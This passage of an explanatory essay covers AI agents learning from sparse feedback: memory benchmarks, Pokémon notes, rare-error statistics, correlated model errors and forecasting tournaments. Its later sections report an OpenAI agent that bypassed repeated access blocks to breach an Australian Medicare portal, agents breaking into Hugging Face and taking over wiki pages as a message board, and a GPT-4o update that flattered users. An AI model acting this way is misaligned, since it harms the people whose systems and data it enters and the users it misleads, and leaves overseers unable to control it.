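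In question 8, the agent must count the verified purchases among the electronics reviews. An agent that has already worked out that electronics is group "g2" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases can answer after one query and score 0.93. An agent that starts afresh needs two or three queries to rediscover this, so it scores between 0.80 and 0.87 if it succeeds, but it often fails. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.16 without memory and 0.38 with its full history, and much of the difference came from avoiding scores of zero.

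After question 20, the researchers added a column with updated electronics prices to the database but left the old price column in place. A query that uses the old column still runs and returns a believable number, so the agent finds out that its knowledge is out of date only because the benchmark marks the answer wrong. In a company where nobody checked the answers, it could keep quoting old prices for years.

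Asawa and colleagues report that agents often formed a wrong belief early in a series and struggled to give it up, even after learning from this feedback that their answers were wrong.

Sometimes agents made the opposite mistake and overreacted. In one sales forecasting run, an agent scored 0.945 and decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then forecast flat sales of about 228 a year for the next five years. Its next score was almost the same, 0.936, but the agent concluded that it had predicted too few, so it forecast growth from 321 to 580. Each score covered 75 forecasts, so the agent could not tell from it which product's forecasts were off. People make much the same error when they adjust to every outcome in a noisy field.

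Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats systems designed to manage memory. Their results mostly support this, with some exceptions.

| Model | How it carried experience forward | Share of available gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which summarises as the history grows | 23.9% | $38.60 |
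| Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the agent edits | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the agent edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and Claude Code was close enough that chance could explain the gap. The notepads and ACE did worse, presumably because they discarded details that were useful later.

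The benchmark also favours keeping everything in context, because its longest series has only 120 problems. A hiring agent that had handled 100,000 applications could not fit them all into its context, and would have to summarise them, search them or retrain on them. Asawa and colleagues did not test weight updates, and they acknowledge that real deployments may last much longer than their tests.

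### A wrong note in Pokémon

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports stronger results with newer models. According to IT之家's Chinese account of the study, *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 on the database series with memory and 0.655 without. Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without.

If Anthropic used the original scoring, both models captured about 53% of the available gain. Sonnet 4.6 captured 25% with its full history and 44% in Claude Code. But the newer models also did much better than the older ones without any memory. Even starting afresh, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the best older system did with all its experience (0.55). A stronger model seems able to work out on the spot some of what a weaker one has to remember. The comparison between generations is only approximate, because Anthropic was testing its own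 models and may have set up the task differently.

The study's most useful example for low-feedback domains comes from the video game Pokémon Red, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes it in detail. The player has to cross a cave system, Mt. Moon, from west to east. Near the western entrance is a Pokémon Center, a building where the player's creatures recover, but Claude wrote in its notes that the building was on the eastern side. So whenever it left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave.

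Anthropic's researchers then had the model review the same notes offline. It compared them with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

Claude got immediate feedback each time it fell off the ledge. But it interpreted each fall using the incorrect note, so more feedback of the same kind did not help. A second record that the error had not affected did help.

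This repair worked because the log contained the answer. Someone reviewing a hiring agent's log could find that the agent had misread an applicant's employment dates or confused two people with the same name, but not how a rejected applicant would have performed, because no episode contained that information.

Anthropic also used Pokémon to compare what models write down. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had filled 413 files with nearly a million characters of notes and had won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had ten files and four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded things that soon changed, and once spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly kept strategies and rules it had tested.

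This evidence doesn't establish that fewer notes are better. Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic describes one run for each model, not a statistical comparison. Fable 5 is also far more capable and would probably have won more badges with either set of habits. The corrected note is a single example too, but its cause is easier to see because the researchers changed the notes and kept the same game.

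Other tests in the study concern organising documents more than learning from results. In one, Claude reviewed about 350,000 internal documents from a software company and built a wiki of linked pages. On a set of 25 questions, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria with the wiki and a search tool, compared with 53% using search alone, according to a post on a Korean machine learning forum, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The post also reports that the wiki brought no clear benefit on a task where finding one document was usually enough, and that unverified guesses and outdated notes made later work worse. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) adds that reviewing memory takes a lot of computation and that too much stored information can still overload an agent.

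### Remembering the right thing

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests how much memory reduces an agent's penalties when getting feedback is itself penalized. An agent sees a stream of small grid puzzles, each with a rule to work out. Every kind of puzzle disappears for a while and later returns with new grids, so the agent can reuse the rule but not the old answer. The only feedback on an answer is whether it was right. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, lists the penalties as one unit for each wrong answer or worked example and 16 for each puzzle the agent never solves.

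According to the post, three agent programs running on GPT-6 Luna barely reduced their costs when they chose what to store. One loaded stored material into its context on nearly all of the 175 returns, but the material was general advice. Another never created its long-term store in 600 sessions. When the researchers told the agents to keep one runnable program for each kind of puzzle, the agents saved between 17% and 62% of the cost that learning could have removed.

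Specific memories did not always help either. On 46 returns, the first program recalled a note that named the puzzle, and it solved the puzzle 52% of the time, compared with 81% on the other 129. The notes may have distracted it, or it may have written more notes about the puzzles it found hardest.

A stored memory, however good, is useless if the agent doesn't see it in time. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a program that had stored a rule for every returning puzzle, but its software picked six memories before reading the puzzle. The right rule was among them on only 40 of the 154 returns where it was available. A hiring agent would have the same problem if its software chose which notes to load before reading the application.

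The instruction to keep a runnable program worked partly because the agent could test the program on the examples it had seen. An agent has no similar way to test a rule such as "avoid applicants who have changed jobs three times", so it may store the rule clearly and specifically, find it every time and apply it perfectly even though the rule is wrong.

### Keeping feedback is different from getting it

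Nearly all of these tests give feedback soon after each decision, so they mainly measure whether agents retain and use it. The results show that agents often don't, which matters in a field where outcomes are rare.

The disease forecasting series in *Continual Learning Bench* is a partial exception. An agent receives patient data from five studies of a fictional disease and repeatedly predicts survival for 36 groups of people. It can see what happened to the patients in the data, but it never learns how accurate its predictions were. Each study also enrolled an unrepresentative set of patients. The agent is therefore like a recruiter who knows how her own hires performed and must draw conclusions about everyone else.

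Seven of the 12 systems did worse here with access to their earlier work than without it, and the average gain was about zero. Asawa and colleagues think spurious correlations in the individual studies misled the agents, although experts had confirmed that the underlying pattern was learnable.

In one run, the agent reached a study whose data lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 groups. Its history contained those variables from earlier studies, but it decided that the groups must belong to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005, when a typical perfect score would have been about 0.16.

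The missing scores don't explain all of this. The series is difficult in other ways, and gains were just as poor in poker, where agents saw the result of every hand. Still, this series is the only one of the six that resembles a low-feedback domain in this respect, and memory did not help agents in it.

Experience can be useful to an agent without any score when its surroundings respond clearly to its actions. UA.News' *AI agents performed better after free exploration* relays a report on an experiment at MIT in which 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on a simulated desert island with no set goal. Afterwards they generally did better on tasks there than identical models that had never been on the island. Six of them had discovered, for example, that a block travels farther if they throw it while jumping. The work had not yet been peer reviewed.

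### How notes can turn into superstitions

When outcomes are rare, an agent that keeps notes may draw firm lessons from very few cases. Suppose 30% of new employees leave a company within a year, whichever recruitment agency they came from. A hiring agent writes a note to avoid an agency if the first three people from it all leave that soon. Any one agency has only a 2.7% chance of getting such a note. But if the company uses 50 agencies, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of them gets an undeserved warning.

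The agent then stops recommending people from that agency, so the company gets no new results that could prove the note wrong. An agency whose first three recruits happen to do well may also get a good reputation it doesn't deserve, but the company keeps hiring from it and will eventually find out. Over time, false warnings will therefore build up in the agent's notes faster than false praise.

People do the same, and the doctor who spread typhoid shows how far experience can mislead someone who trusts it. Notes may make the problem worse because they tend to leave out the uncertainty. For example, after all three people from an agency leave, an agent might write "Avoid this agency." That note reads like company policy, and the agent that finds it next month won't remember how weak the evidence was.

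There is some evidence that an agent can do worse with memory than without it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites research in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

Notes also hurt Sonnet 4.6 at poker. Over 120 hands, it won about 317 big blinds (a standard unit of stakes) when it started each hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Keeping the full history made little difference. One likely reason is that luck decides many hands, so a note based on two or three is often wrong. The opponent also changed several times, and notes about one opponent may have misled the agent about the next.

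An agent without memory cannot come to distrust an agency after three bad hires, and it won't grow more confident simply because it has been doing the job for years. But it keeps whatever prejudices it learned in training and will repeat them in every episode. It also can't learn that an agency really is bad. That would be a serious loss in a field where feedback is plentiful and accurate, but starting afresh may sometimes be better where feedback is sparse and selective.

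Developers can test whether an agent's memories improve its decisions, at least where outcomes eventually become known. They can run the agent beside a copy without the memories and compare their decisions, as the gain measure does. No one can run this test on a human recruiter, because there is no copy of her without her ten years of hiring experience.

Someone reviewing the logs could also catch the false warning about the agency by seeing that it rested on three cases. But the company would have to hire more people from that agency to find out whether the warning was right.

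### What exact records prevent

When feedback comes late, people also misremember what they used to think. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. He had people read about obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who knew how the war had ended rated that ending as more likely than those who did not know, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall their own predictions about President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the things they believed had happened.

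This makes it harder to learn from the few outcomes that arrive. A recruiter who hears that an employee has failed may remember doubting him at the interview. If she thinks she expected the failure, she has no reason to change how she judges people. The longer she waits to hear the outcome, the less she will remember of what she really thought.

An agent's log preserves its predictions as they were made. If the agent gave an applicant an 80% chance of success, the log will still contain that number a year later. After several hundred predictions, the company can check how many of the applicants rated at 80% succeeded. People can do this too if they write their predictions down, but few recruiters do. Software can save an agent's predictions automatically.

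A person or model reading an exact log can still be misled by hindsight. A model that sees the application and the bad appraisal together can easily pick out a detail that seems to explain the failure, such as a short stay in an earlier job, and write a new rule about it, even though the same detail may appear in the files of many people who did well. The agent's recorded reasons are not fully reliable either, since the explanation a model gives for a decision may differ from what produced it.

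Starting afresh helps here because the company can give a new copy of the agent the original file, without the appraisal, and ask for a prediction. The outcome can't influence the copy unless it is in the copy's notes or training. A recruiter who already knows how an employee turned out can't reread his application without that knowledge.

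## Whether large numbers of runs make rare errors visible

Some mistakes are too rare for one person to learn from in a whole career. Suppose an emergency doctor sees 2,000 patients a year for 30 years, or 60,000 in all. Once in every 50,000 cases, on average, she sends home somebody whose back pain comes from a torn aorta. If the chance of this mistake is p in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n cases is:

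1 − (1 − p)^n

| | Cases | Expected errors | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, one year | 2,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Doctor, whole career | 60,000 | 1.2 | 30% |
| Agent | 1 million | 20 | About 1 in 500 million |
| Agent | 10 million | 200 | Effectively zero |

So the doctor has a 30% chance of never making the mistake. If she does make it, she will probably make it only once or twice. An AI agent with the same error rate would make it about 200 times in ten million episodes.

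A clean record also puts only an upper limit on the error rate. By what statisticians call the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. (The rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n to 5%, which makes n × p about 3.) A doctor with 60,000 clean cases can rule out error rates above about 1 in 20,000, but she can't tell 1 in 50,000 from 1 in a million. To be confident that her rate was below 1 in 50,000, she would need 150,000 clean cases, or two and a half careers' worth.

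Reviewers can also look for a cause when they have 200 examples, whereas a doctor with one such case can't tell a cause from a coincidence. If 150 of the 200 patients were under 40, compared with only a third of all patients, the agent is probably ruling out a torn aorta too readily in young people.

### Finding 200 errors in ten million episodes

The formula counts all errors, including those nobody notices. An agent's log would contain millions of decisions to send patients home, and the 200 wrong ones might look much like the rest.

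The hospital could run an automatic check over the log. Suppose the check is very good: it catches all 200 errors and wrongly flags only 1% of the sound episodes. There are 9,999,800 sound episodes, so it raises 99,998 false alarms. The share of its flags that are real is:

200 / (200 + 99,998) ≈ 0.2%

Reviewing every flag at ten minutes each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. After several hundred false alarms in a row, the reviewer might also start dismissing flags too quickly and miss a real error.

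Half of the check's flags would be real only if it wrongly flagged about one sound episode in 50,000, which is as rare as the error itself. A second check that also flags 1% of sound episodes would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. About 1,000 sound episodes would then be flagged by both checks, and one in six of the episodes flagged by both would contain a real error. If both checks wrongly flag the same episodes, the second adds little.

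Following up a random sample is a good way to find common mistakes but not rare ones. If the hospital phoned 10,000 patients one month after their visits, it would quickly discover a mistake that affects one patient in 100, but it would have only an 18% chance of reaching any patient whose torn aorta had been missed.

The hospital would do much better to match its log reliably against later hospital admissions and death records than to use a very accurate check that ignores outcomes. The list of people treated for a torn aorta within a month of being sent home would be short, and it should include most of the 200 errors.

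Hiring has no equivalent list for rejected applicants, so running a hiring agent ten million times instead of 60,000 would produce more errors that nobody sees.

### Forecasting errors before they happen

Ideally, a developer would know about a rare error before anybody relied on the agent. The usual test is to ask a model some questions once each and count the bad answers. If 1,000 questions produce no bad answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 30,000 failures in ten million uses.

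Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each question. They estimate how likely a model is to give a particular bad answer if someone asks the same question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request on the first attempt might still comply once in 10,000 attempts. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the chance of a bad answer for every test question.
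2. Take the ten questions with the highest chances.
3. Work out how quickly the highest chance rises as the number of questions grows.
4. Extend that trend to the number of questions expected in real use.

The trend is a straight line when −log(−log p) is plotted against log n, where p is the chance of a bad answer on the worst of n questions. This means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, by a third in the made-up example below.

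| Number of questions | −log₁₀ p | Chance of a bad answer on the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

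A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 200 errors could mean 20 or 2,000. The forecast is still more useful than knowing only that a test found no errors. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole set of questions. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

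The method can also estimate the chance of at least one bad answer when the risk varies from question to question:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single question is likely to produce a bad answer.

The extrapolation covered at most a factor of 1,000 and depended on real users asking the same kinds of question as the testers. The bigger problem for low-feedback domains is that somebody has to specify in advance what counts as a bad answer. Instructions for making chlorine gas are likely to mention bleach, so a program can search for that word, but no such word identifies a decision to reject a good applicant. A hospital could test an agent on old cases with known diagnoses, but that would rely on outcomes somebody had already collected.

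### When copies make the same mistake

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same weaknesses. This makes mistakes easier to investigate. A developer who hears about one missed torn aorta can give the case to another copy, change one detail at a time to see what causes the error, and search the logs for similar patients. A correction then reaches every copy, as in Greenblatt's "learn once, deploy many". Doctors who miss the same condition may do so for different reasons, so one correction may not help them all.

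Agreement between copies of an agent is weak evidence that they are right. If two doctors each miss one torn aorta in 50,000 cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one only once in 2.5 billion cases. But if a second copy of an agent repeats 90% of the first copy's mistakes, asking it for a second opinion would catch only 20 out of 200 errors.

Using a different model helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

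Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, possibly because a good model gets the easy questions right, so the questions it misses are more likely to contain a tempting wrong answer. People might fall for some of the same answers. But on creative tasks, at least, a study that Kim and colleagues cite found that models' responses were much more alike than people's.

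Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions. They compared some of these ratings with their own, and the models tended to differ from the researchers in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results, because if a researcher underrated an applicant, every model would appear to overrate that person.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 good recruiters would have turned them down too.

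This affects feedback as well as applicants. If one company wrongly rejects somebody, her later success at another company is evidence of the mistake, but that evidence never exists if every company rejects her.

Newer models still make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote may have done worse partly because it included weaker models, but identifying the best model requires an answer key.

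At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question had four options, 15 people guessing at random would do about as well, so this figure alone wouldn't show that the models' combined knowledge covers nearly all the questions.

Agreement among many models can also point to a mistake in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Counting votes cannot show whether the models shared a misconception or the answer key was wrong.

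### Millions of ratings, one wrong lesson

Plentiful feedback can make a model worse if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

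The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

These ratings were plentiful and fast, but they recorded whether people liked an answer rather than whether it helped them. Someone who asks about leaving a job might rate an encouraging reply highly and learn only months later that it was bad advice. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". As with a biased judge model, more ratings of this kind would not have helped.

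Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It decided to trust the test results and user feedback over the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

In this case, the testers' intuition did better than a large amount of data. They had experience judging how models behave and saw each reply immediately, so they may have had the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. We can't tell from one success how often such doubts are false alarms.

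Widespread use exposed the model's sycophancy quickly. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began restoring the old version on Monday. But sycophancy was not a rare error, and anyone could see it by reading the conversations. OpenAI could have caught it with a much smaller sample if it had measured sycophancy.

### An error that stayed in the logs for two months

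A case from 2026 is closer to the problem of finding one bad run among a huge number. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

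| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

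OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's systems also failed to detect the breach.

The agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, so it had received immediate feedback. Its developers learned about the breach only through a later review of what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI also did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, in July (Fortune, 2026).

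That second breach prompted a wider search, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI was going back through 50 petabytes of records month by month, using AI to help, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations. That is not a count of confirmed breaches, because OpenAI also sends notices when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public.

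OpenAI could search old runs for a newly discovered kind of mistake because it still had the records. Such a search would be impossible with human professionals. A hospital that realises its doctors have been missing a certain sign, for example, can't review what each of them considered in every consultation for the past year.

Even so, it took almost two months to find that the agent had done something it should not have, although a reviewer could see the mistake by reading the records of that run. If a patient were wrongly sent home, the records alone would not show what happened afterwards.

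### Learning from users' corrections

People who use an agent sometimes correct its mistakes as part of their own work. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turns these corrections into training data. They tested it on a tool that suggests code as programmers type.

The system records the text just before and just after the programmer's cursor, and what the model suggested in between. Once the programmer moves on, the system treats the code left in that gap as the right answer, so nobody has to rate the suggestion. A second model trims the code to the part the programmer needed at the time. After further quality checks, the developers train the suggestion model to produce that code straight away.

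Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers at Tencent Cloud accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Other changes during those months might explain some of this increase. Users outside the company, whose code was not in the training data, accepted 25.0% of the old model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new model's. This supports Reed's view that putting agents to work can create new data.

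These corrections are better evidence than a thumbs-up because the programmer has to make the code work. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes leave a quick workaround in place. The acceptance rate has a similar weakness, because a programmer can accept code that later turns out to be faulty.

The tool had more than 10,000 daily users, who each made an average of 273 requests. At about 2.7 million requests a day, an error that occurs once in 50,000 requests would happen about 55 times every day. But the main training set contained only 50,000 examples, and the developers deliberately included fewer edits that were surprising to a model. This makes sense for improving ordinary suggestions, since many surprising edits are large blocks of pasted text, but it could also remove the few examples of a rare mistake. A system built to catch rare errors would probably have to keep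 the most surprising edits for someone to examine.

Dong and colleagues work with corrections that arrive within minutes or hours. They write that over days or weeks, it becomes hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final result. A recruiter could correct an agent's hiring shortlist immediately, but her correction would record only her beliefs about the applicants.

### Professions also pool their experience

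A fair comparison for ten million agent episodes is the combined experience of many doctors, not one. It would take about 167 careers to see ten million patients, and at the same error rate those doctors would also miss about 200 torn aortas between them. About 50 of the doctors would never miss one, and another 60 would miss exactly one. The profession as a whole would have enough cases to see a pattern, though no single doctor would.

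Professions have built institutions to find rare problems. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, so an airline can learn from a near miss that none of its own crews has had. Drug regulators also collect reports, because a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26% chance of including even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. They keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale, and check whether any reaction appears unusually often with it.

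These reporting systems miss many problems because someone has to recognise each one and make the effort to report it. But if doctors reported only one in ten of 200 missed torn aortas, those 20 reports might still be enough to prompt a warning. A company could learn less from ten million complete agent logs if it didn't know what happened to the patients.

If the company did get the outcomes, its logs would include the patients who did well, whereas a collection of incident reports usually doesn't show how many similar cases went right. The company could also test a correction on old cases before using it.

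AI companies are much less organised about sharing what they learn with one another. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over pages of a German wiki and used them as a message board. According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator noticed the traffic in June, and OpenAI said it had historically treated such behaviour "largely as a research question". OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, Fortune (2026) wrote, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The AI Incident Database collects public reports, including some on the Medicare breach, but it can't include incidents that nobody has made public.

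Pooling reports also works poorly when a mistake looks like an ordinary event. In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it than among those on a placebo. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, so seeing the risk clearly required comparing patients on the drug with similar patients who were not taking it.

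Wrongly rejecting an applicant is a mistake of this kind, because most applicants are rejected and one more rejection doesn't look unusual. To find out how often it happens, a company could hire a few randomly chosen applicants its agent advised against, but it would have to pay them whether or not they were any good.

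## How agents compare with people in forecasting, research and untidy work

Few companies would pay for that experiment, so the best comparisons between agents and people come from fields where the answer eventually becomes known, or where someone can at least judge the work. Forecasting is the most thoroughly studied of these. AI research and programming also provide some evidence, and agents there may get a score for every attempt or no score at all.

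All four differences affect these comparisons, so no single result can show what any one of them contributes. But the results can suggest how the gap between people and agents changes as feedback gets worse. Suppose people get 90% of cases right where feedback is good and 60% where it is poor, and agents get 85% right where it is good. If poor feedback limits agents as much as it limits people, agents should fall to about 55%, leaving the gap unchanged. If it limits them more, as Patel believes, they might fall to 40%. If it limits them less, they might fall only to 65%, which is much worse than before but better than people.

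### Political experts before and after anyone kept score

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and were less accurate than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Even in their own specialities, they were no more accurate than well-informed outsiders. We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since the events were hard to foresee and commentators rarely had to face a record of their mistakes.

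In 2011, a US intelligence research agency started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues entered it with thousands of volunteers, who answered questions with clear deadlines and received scores. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a course on probability and common biases, and some to teams. The course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Teams also did better than people working alone. They then put the top 2% of forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

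The organisers made the learning environment kinder by asking questions with definite answers and scoring every forecast, though politics itself had not become more predictable. They also left out vague and distant questions, so part of the improvement since Tetlock's first study may come from easier questions. The evidence for gains from training and teamwork is stronger, because all the groups of volunteers answered the same questions.

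Most of the studies below use the Brier score. For a forecast with probability p, it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true chance is q, the expected score is:

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

Part of a Brier score comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove, and the rest comes from the forecaster's own error. For an event with a true chance of 30%, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, only 0.04 better than somebody who answers 50%. Small differences in Brier scores can therefore matter, but measuring them takes many questions.

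### AI systems catch up with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which compares how well people and AI systems forecast future events. Half of the questions concern data series, such as share prices or economic statistics. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often concern one-off events. FRI's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. FRI projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

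AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If this system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time, so equal accuracy is plausible but not proven.

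AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, before any system outranked them on market questions. One would expect this order if agents were weaker where past cases are less useful. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) made a similar argument in April, when superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By 11 August, the best AI led by 76.6 to 75.6, according to Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026). So even if the remaining gap on market questions reflected less feedback, it closed within months.

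Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, shows that the superforecasters' score fell because the scale changed, not because they got worse, since all their forecasts date from July 2024. The best AI did improve. In April it scored about half a point below the market price on the day forecasts were due, and in August it scored about four points above it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compares a single set of human forecasts from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but FRI also says the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. FRI planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

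A more basic difficulty with the market questions is that forecasters could see the market's price from ten days before the deadline. Of the 527 AI and human entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting that price unchanged. There was reasonably good evidence of beating it only for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, and even that evidence isn't statistically significant after a correction for testing 527 entries at once. Dominus argues that the correction is too strict for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

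FRI also ran its own baseline models on the same questions, with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored about 71. A market price summarises the judgement of many people with money at stake, so most of these models' apparent skill came from other people's forecasts. This is an extreme case of the first difference, learning from what people have recorded. Dominus's result does not show that the leading AI systems merely copy, because the superforecasters saw the price too and those systems have search tools that the baseline models may lack.

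### Tournaments between bots and people

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, the Hindustan Times reported. AI systems also came second and fifth in the online forecasting competition, which had hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

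Metaculus runs a closer comparison between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
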